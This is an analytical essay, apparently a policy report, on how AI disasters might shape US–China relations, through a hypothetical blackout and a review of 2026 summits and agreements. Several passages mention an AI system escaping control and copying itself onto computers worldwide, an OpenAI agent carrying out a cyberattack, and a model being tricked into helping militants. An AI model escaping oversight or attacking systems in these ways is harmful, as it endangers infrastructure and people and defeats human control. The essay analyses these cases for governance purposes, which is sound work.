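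Fear of a second attack makes mistaken retaliation more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving a real attack unanswered would do the United States 20 points of harm and that retaliating for an accident would do it 80. It should retaliate only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the power failure was an attack. If it expects another attack within days, the harm from leaving the first unanswered might rise to 80, and the threshold would fall to 50 percent. RAND's players reasoned in a similar way, leaning towards more aggressive responses when they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

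Military AI could turn such a mistake into a chain of mistakes. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. For that dialogue, Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a crisis into four phases:

1. **Initiation:** an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a dangerous way.
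2. **Action:** other states observe what the system does, such as jamming a signal or firing a weapon.
3. **Effect:** the action kills people or destroys something.
4. **Response:** the injured state repairs the damage, confronts the state it holds responsible, or retaliates.

The response may also depend on AI, which can fail too and start the cycle again. In the power failure, an American system for detecting intruders might wrongly trace the fault to a Chinese military network and disable that network. The Chinese government would see an unprovoked attack, and its own automated defences might already have retaliated.

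This resemblance between accidents and attacks makes hostility more likely, though rivals have found ways to limit the danger, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes similar hotlines for AI emergencies, partly because a terrorist group could make an attack seem to come from another country.

A government can use a telephone line to deny responsibility, though, even when it is guilty, as Moscow did after Chernobyl. Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, therefore wants crisis channels to include technical ways of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act. Colin Kahl, another participant, wants both governments to promise never to fake official messages with AI and to agree on ways to verify voices and texts. Without such checks, a forged call during a blackout could do more harm than no call.

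### Harm to both rivals

A month after the power failure, the electricity is back on and each government has counted its losses. Shared suffering tends to favour cooperation, as it did when both Greece and Turkey needed rescuers in 1999. The runaway AI system partly resembles that case, because it damaged both countries and neither wants it back.

The United States and China blamed each other for Covid-19 even though it harmed both. An AI disaster would also rarely harm both countries equally. If it cut off electricity in both, and China restored power in two days while the United States took a week, Americans might suspect that China had known what was coming. Chinese generals might see the slow American recovery as a sign of weakness.

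### Help that a rival can accept

After an earthquake, even an enemy can send blankets and rescue dogs. After the power failure, it could send generators, but the most useful help would be information about which programs to look for and how to remove them. The recipient would worry that the sender had hidden something in the software or would discover weaknesses in its grid. Pakistan refused Indian helicopter crews in 2005, and a government would probably be even less willing to let a rival's engineers into its control rooms.

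Some information is safer to exchange. Chan suggests that the United States and China tell each other about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of what those people asked the models to do. This would help both countries without exposing much of either one's defences. It would also attract little attention, like the exchange of hurricane data between American and Cuban scientists.

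Help after an AI disaster seems less likely than earthquake relief to create public sympathy, because analysts comparing computer records don't make the front page the way a rescue from the rubble does. It could still support quiet technical work that lasts longer.

### A danger that continues

Sympathy after an earthquake fades partly because the emergency ends. An escaped AI system may leave copies of itself on computers around the world, and other developers may build systems that can do the same. This continuing danger would give governments a reason to keep talking after public interest fades, much as Cuba's continuing need for food turned a single purchase after Hurricane Michelle into years of trade.

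In the attack, the continuing danger is a group of people who may strike again. By the end of the first month, American investigators find that the militants used a Chinese model. China answers, correctly, that anyone could have downloaded it. If Americans come to believe that China is protecting or supplying the group, relations could follow the pattern of India and Pakistan, where militant attacks repeatedly ended periods of improvement.

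A second attack may also be easier to carry out than the first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected, mainly because of a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to relieve. Small groups would then become credible suspects alongside states. That could protect an innocent government from blame, but it would also make a guilty government's denials more believable.

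If nobody knows what caused an AI disaster, each government has to prepare for both another accident and another attack. Sharing what it learns would help guard against accidents, but might be reckless if the disaster was an attack.

### A technology that both rivals want

Earthquakes give neither side anything to compete for, whereas the United States and China both see AI as a source of wealth and military power. Nuclear technology is the closest precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons after their partial test ban. The ozone treaty was easier to agree on because there were substitutes for CFCs, but nothing could replace advanced AI in the same way.

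*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the AI race to argue that a warning shot would do little to slow it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first country to deploy a powerful system gains 100 points and the other gains nothing. Whichever country goes first, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses 100 points. Going first is therefore worth 80 points on average, compared with −20 for going second.

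Now suppose the power failure convinces both governments that a disaster would mean a loss of 300 points. Going first is then worth only 40 points and going second −60, but the difference is still 100, so each has as much reason as before to beat the other. If each also believes that its own system is safer, the power failure speeds up the race, because letting the rival go first now looks more dangerous.

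| Choice | If a disaster costs 100 | If a disaster costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 80 | 40 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −20 | −60 |
| Both hold back (added here) | 50 | 50 |

The conclusion changes if both countries can hold back, which is worth 50 points to each (last row). When a disaster takes away 100 points, a government still gains by cheating, because cheating is worth 80. When a disaster takes away 300, cheating is worth only 40, so neither government would want to cheat as long as it was sure that the other was holding back. A warning shot could make an agreement worth keeping, but it would not create the trust or inspections needed to reach one. In the paper's own model, a disaster slows the race only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

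Inspection is difficult because military and civilian AI can look identical. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies enforce visible differences between the two, such as separate hardware. Contributors also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself causes accidents because competitors neglect safety. Two governments that believed different arguments could draw opposite lessons from the same power failure.

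Governments also have domestic reasons to protect the developer at fault. In European exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals exploited a fictional model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance. Then a competing model appeared that had few safeguards and was free for anyone to run, so restraining the first developer no longer gave the government much control. Beijing would face the same difficulty after the attack on the grids, while Washington watched how it responded.

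### The case for cooperation

The argument for cooperation starts from self-preservation. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's essay *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, so a shared perception of threat might be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. He notes that states agreed on a convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation even as international politics grew more fragmented.

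Greminger supports a "light" global compact with common definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and arrangements for a collective response, and he wants governments to act before a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that cooperation is realistic if the leading AI powers come to understand the risks of a race. They might understand those risks sooner after a disaster than through essays and conferences. The hotline of 1963 and the nuclear conventions of 1986 are the best historical support for this hope.

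Governments might act on AI before a disaster happens. *Warning shots a theory*, a post from 2026, argues that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but that advanced AI threatens them too, so they should treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival. The post compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before the first explosion.

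The comparison with nuclear weapons is not very reassuring. After 1945, both superpowers said they wanted disarmament, but they disagreed about how to do it and built tens of thousands of warheads. Their leaders understood the danger but feared being the only side without the weapon.

### The case for doubt

*Will there be warning shots?* gives a reason to doubt that a limited disaster would prevent a final one. A superintelligent system intent on harm would be unlikely to make a mistake that people could survive, so a recoverable disaster would probably come from a much weaker system. Developers could then blame the disaster on that weakness. If militants had tricked a model into helping them, for example, its maker might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed.

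The supplement also points to Covid-19, after which research on making viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions, even though a laboratory accident was a possible cause. But it allows that politicians who already feared superintelligence could use a lesser AI disaster as an occasion to act. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 in this way, although Iraq had not carried them out. The earthquakes of 1999 helped Greek ministers in much the same way.

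In 2026, researchers who favour halting the development of superintelligence set out eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The table applies them to the power failure. The ratings are rough, and several are debatable.

| Criterion | What it requires | Runaway system | AI-assisted attack | Unknown cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
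| Timely | There is still time for prevention | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain |
| Visceral | The harm makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | It upsets what people believed | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Yes | Partly | Disputed |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
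| Response available | A workable policy has advocates ready | Partly | Partly | Partly |

These criteria concern restraint on AI rather than better relations between rivals. After the power failure, for example, Americans could demand strict new laws and still blame China. The criteria also treat attribution loosely, since the public only has to believe that AI was responsible. The events of November 2026 suggest that people form such a belief easily. For two nuclear-armed governments, however, a mistaken belief about who was behind a disaster is worse than no belief.

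Backlash is the hardest criterion to meet, because a disaster can increase demand for the technology that caused it. Attackers with AI can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them, so defenders want AI too. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI model Claude to run much of a cyberattack, and argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Similarly, if someone used AI to help start a pandemic, governments would want AI to design vaccines.

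This makes a good deal of sense, since a power company without AI might be an easy target. But the cybersecurity researcher Justin Cappos, whom Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote, thinks AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Hurried repairs can also disable a system, as the NSA's outage showed.

Using more AI for defence may also frighten the other side. A program that finds weaknesses in the American grid could probably find them in the Chinese one. Xiao Qian, replying to Sisson, describes the AI competition between the two countries as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. After the power failure, both governments could want to prevent another and still alarm each other with the systems they bought to do so.

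### The power failure after a year

The runaway system offers the best prospects for cooperation. Within a year the two governments might agree to report any loss of control over an AI system that could affect other countries, and to keep a contact point open at all hours, much as they do for reactor accidents. They could build on the official dialogue on AI that the American and Chinese leaders agreed to launch in May 2026, as CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records. But AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose existence was one of the conditions that helped after Chernobyl. Even with such an agreement, the race to build better systems would probably continue.

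This outcome also depends on what the governments do in the first week. If the United States retaliated on the third day and investigators found the runaway system on the tenth, the two governments would have a common enemy but also a conflict they had created themselves. An apology might be possible if the retaliation had only disabled some computers, but it would be much harder if people had died.

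After the attack, police in the two countries might share information about the militants, and both governments would use AI to strengthen their grids. The United States might restrict Chinese models, which China would see as another attempt to hold back its industry. Whether relations improved would probably depend less on the attack than on how China handled the first American request for the developer's records. A quick and complete answer would be convincing because China would have to give something up to provide it. A refusal could look like guilt even if the reasons for it were innocent.

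If the cause were unknown, the year might resemble the long argument over Covid-19. Each government would investigate its own grid, withhold the most sensitive findings and doubt the other's report. *Preparing for a warning shot* identifies ambiguous events like this as especially worth preparing for. People within each country would also struggle to agree. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get their information from such different sources that they seem to live in different realities. Some Americans would be certain China had caused the blackout, and others would blame an AI company. A second power failure would probably convince both groups that they had been right.

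## What AI incidents have done to US–China relations so far

The real incidents so far have been much smaller than the invented power failure. In 2026 AI models found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, an OpenAI agent carried out a cyberattack, and the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times that year and agreed to hold talks on AI. Most of the meetings were scheduled before the first of these incidents, so they are weak evidence that the incidents brought the two leaders together.

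### Talks before 2026

In November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials and experts did so in Geneva in May 2024, with little success. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its controls on chip exports. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) agrees that the talks had no significant results, but thinks they identified areas that needed more work. He was Biden's national security adviser at the time, so he had a stake in the talks' success.

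In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone disputes that principle, yet Sullivan writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so China had to disagree publicly with its partner.

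No AI accident prompted these steps, so the incidents of 2026 did not start AI diplomacy between the two countries, though they may have revived it. The Geneva talks had led to no second round, and Sullivan was still calling for sustained high-level talks in January 2026.

Trade diplomacy was much more active. Trump and Xi had met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed on a truce in their trade war. The next month Trump announced that he would visit Beijing in April 2026 and that Xi would come to the United States later that year. Both men also expected to attend summits in Shenzhen in November and Miami in December. The Beijing visit was delayed until May. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), written afterward, describes it as probably the first of four meetings that year.

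### The spring alarm and the Beijing summit

The alarm in spring 2026 was about what AI might soon do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found long-hidden security flaws, an ability attackers could use to break into computers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that criminals or others might use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. Singer expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon.

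The American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April to discuss the danger of losing control of AI systems. Their *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) reports that, during the visit, a newspaper profile of Bessent confirmed that AI would be on the summit's agenda and described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks.

On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent said that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). They also agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reports few major new deals and describes the strategic competition as unchanged. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai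 said the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

The alarm probably affected what the leaders discussed at the summit, though it did not cause the summit. The best evidence is that Bessent had warned about people using powerful models to attack banks, and the proposed protocol was supposed to stop people from misusing such models. A general wish for better relations would not have led so directly to that subject.

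Chinese interest in the subject had other sources too. Singer notes that China had begun to invest more in AI safety since Geneva, and that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled those of his own company. Such research takes longer than the few weeks between the alarm and the summit, so the alarm may have mattered more in Washington, while Beijing was already moving towards a conversation it had avoided in 2024. An agenda for the Beijing visit drafted before the alarm would help to settle this, because if it already included AI safety, the alarm added urgency at most.

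### How each side explained the other's interest

Bessent said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States led in AI, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance". He did not attribute the talks to a shared fright. In July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, saying the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

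Each side was thus telling its own public that the other had agreed to talk out of weakness. Such statements are poor evidence of motive, because a government faces less criticism at home if it appears to negotiate from strength. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a less flattering reason from former American officials, who thought talks about safety would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. If they are right, some officials would have wanted the dialogue even if no incident had alarmed them.

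### The summer's attack and the copying dispute

Two very different problems arose between the Beijing summit and Xi's visit to Washington. One was a cyberattack by an OpenAI agent, which Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed that summer. People had feared that AI could carry out such an attack, and this one showed that it could. But the agent was American, so Washington had no reason to accuse Beijing, and Beijing had little to gain by offering help. Neither government mentioned the attack when announcing what they agreed in September.

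The two countries also quarrelled directly over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies complained that Chinese rivals were doing this. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that, in talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice. On 8 September three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

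An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several. The disagreement affects how much the United States thinks it has lost. If copying explains most of China's progress, any exchange of technical knowledge looks dangerous, including one about safety. Singer, who supports talks on how to test models, wants both sides to withhold the methods they use to make models disclose sensitive data.

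The copying dispute resembled the quarrel over Covid-19 in that one government accused the other's side of causing harm and the other denied doing anything wrong, but it was far less damaging. The accusation came about two weeks before Xi was due in Washington. Either leader could easily have used it as a reason to cancel, but the visit went ahead. Intellectual property was already on the agenda, so the two governments could argue about copying without ending their other business.

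### The agreement in Washington

US and Chinese officials held their first AI session in September, during their eighth round of economic and trade talks and shortly before the leaders met, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent used those preparatory meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents.

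After Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced an AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

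The channel is the outcome most likely to have resulted partly from actual incidents. It concerns accidents and misbehaviour, whereas the protocol proposed in May concerned misuse by outsiders. American politicians and technology leaders had also been calling for stricter regulation for several weeks. But a channel is an old and obvious remedy, and a negotiator preparing for a summit would probably have considered one even without the incidents.

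Trump's agreement to a communication channel is weak evidence that the incidents changed his mind about AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and that Xi was more measured. Trump also said during the September visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could accept a channel while still thinking the danger exaggerated, because it does not slow American companies or limit what they may build.

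The speed of the agreement is more impressive. Biden and Xi took over a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, whereas Trump and Xi agreed on the channel a little more than four months after the Beijing summit. The alarm may have shortened the negotiation, but so may better trade relations or the fact that the two governments left the difficult details for later. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

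### Chip controls and a promise in Shenzhen

On 10 November, a week before leaving for China, Bessent told an audience in New York that the AI dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

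The day before Bessent's speech, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed. This suggests the year's incidents had persuaded neither government to accept even a mild multilateral commitment, although the two had just agreed to alert each other. Because both made the same choice, their absence is not evidence of hostility between them. Trump objected to international rules in general, and repeated at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules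 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The US Commerce Department gave better evidence of rivalry on 16 November, when it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in overseas data centres. A spying scandal at the American chipmaker Nvidia added to the tension. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug, warm words and a rare welcome by Xi at the airport.

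Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise from the same interview. One says humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, while the other says only that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would leave out smaller actions such as shooting down a drone. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's appeal to keep AI under human control but mentions no agreement about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

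If both governments confirm the promise in writing, it will extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to military force more generally. That would be a considerable step, but it would build on wording negotiated before any of the year's incidents. Neither Bessent's nor Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions the mid-November technology outages, which many Americans blamed on AI.

| Step in 2026 | What was already planned or under way | What an alarm or incident may have added |
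|---|---|---|
| Agreement in May to start AI talks | Trump's visit to Beijing | Urgency about criminals and others misusing powerful models |
| AI session and incident channel in September | Xi's return visit, the trade talks and the AI talks agreed in May | A stronger reason to discuss accidents |
| Reported promise in November on military decisions | The Shenzhen summit and the 2024 nuclear statement | Nothing visible |

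### Why the order of events proves little

Each of these steps followed some AI incident or alarm, but in a year with many incidents this was almost bound to happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that notable AI incidents occur at random about twice a month and have no effect on diplomacy. There would still be about an 86 percent chance of at least one incident in the 30 days before a given agreement, and about a 65 percent chance that all three agreements would follow an incident within 30 days.

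The content of an agreement is therefore better evidence than its date of whether an incident led to it. By that standard, the case for the May protocol is fairly strong, because it addressed the specific danger that had alarmed Bessent. The case is weaker for the incident channel, and there is none for the reported promise on military decisions, which nobody has linked to a military accident.

### Fear of a capability and harm already done

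Fear of what AI could do seems to have helped diplomacy more than any harm it had already caused. Bessent warned about the banks before any attack on that scale had occurred, and a plan to limit misuse followed within weeks. The copying of American models, which Washington blamed on Chinese companies, led to a public accusation. The attack by OpenAI's agent had no visible effect on relations.

The reason for this difference may be that a danger that has not yet materialised has no victims and no culprit, so neither government needs to defend itself or demand compensation. Both can also imagine becoming victims. The superpowers set a precedent when they agreed on a hotline to prevent nuclear war. In disaster diplomacy's terms, the talks of 2026 were mostly about prevention, and public sympathy played no part in them.

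The comparison is rough because the copying dispute was about commercial advantage rather than safety. An accident in which a Chinese model damaged American hospitals might have led to a very different conversation from the one about copying Claude. The larger fear may also have mattered only because smaller harms had made it believable. A warning about banks would have been less convincing if attackers had not already been using AI.

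Fear also strengthened the rivalry. In November Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using was for American companies to keep their lead. He treated a danger from AI as a reason both to talk to China and to stay ahead of it, and saw no conflict because he thought the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Safety talks and competition are harder for China to separate. Chinese officials in Geneva had wanted relief from chip controls, and in 2026 they accepted talks on safety while the controls became tighter.

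### Whether the incidents sped up diplomacy or restarted it

The events of 2026 fit Kelman's view of disasters as catalysts. The stricter test is whether officials with authority to make concessions were already in direct talks. On trade, they clearly were. Bessent was a leading negotiator, and his Chinese counterparts could discuss AI with him without arranging a new forum. On AI itself, however, public diplomacy had stalled after the statement of November 2024.

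The spring alarm seems to have added a subject to diplomacy that was going well, rather than restarted diplomacy that had stopped. The AI session took place inside a trade negotiation, and the leaders who approved its results were meeting on dates largely fixed for other reasons. Without those scheduled meetings, the same alarm might have led only to speeches.

Evidence of secret diplomacy could change this judgement. The alarm mattered less than it seems if American and Chinese officials were quietly discussing AI throughout 2025, and harm already done mattered more if Chinese negotiators privately cited the attack by OpenAI's agent when they asked for an incident channel.

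The small size of the incidents further limits the comparison. None of them killed thousands of people or left either government wondering whether it was under attack. They can show that two rivals will add a fairly undemanding safety measure to talks they already want, but not how the same rivals would behave after a blackout in both countries, when they would have to use the incident channel to share bad news that each side had reasons to doubt.

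There is also no lasting effect to measure yet. Less than three months have passed since the agreement on the channel, and after the Shenzhen summit neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to strain relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and the AI talks continue, that will show that both governments value the talks for their own sake.
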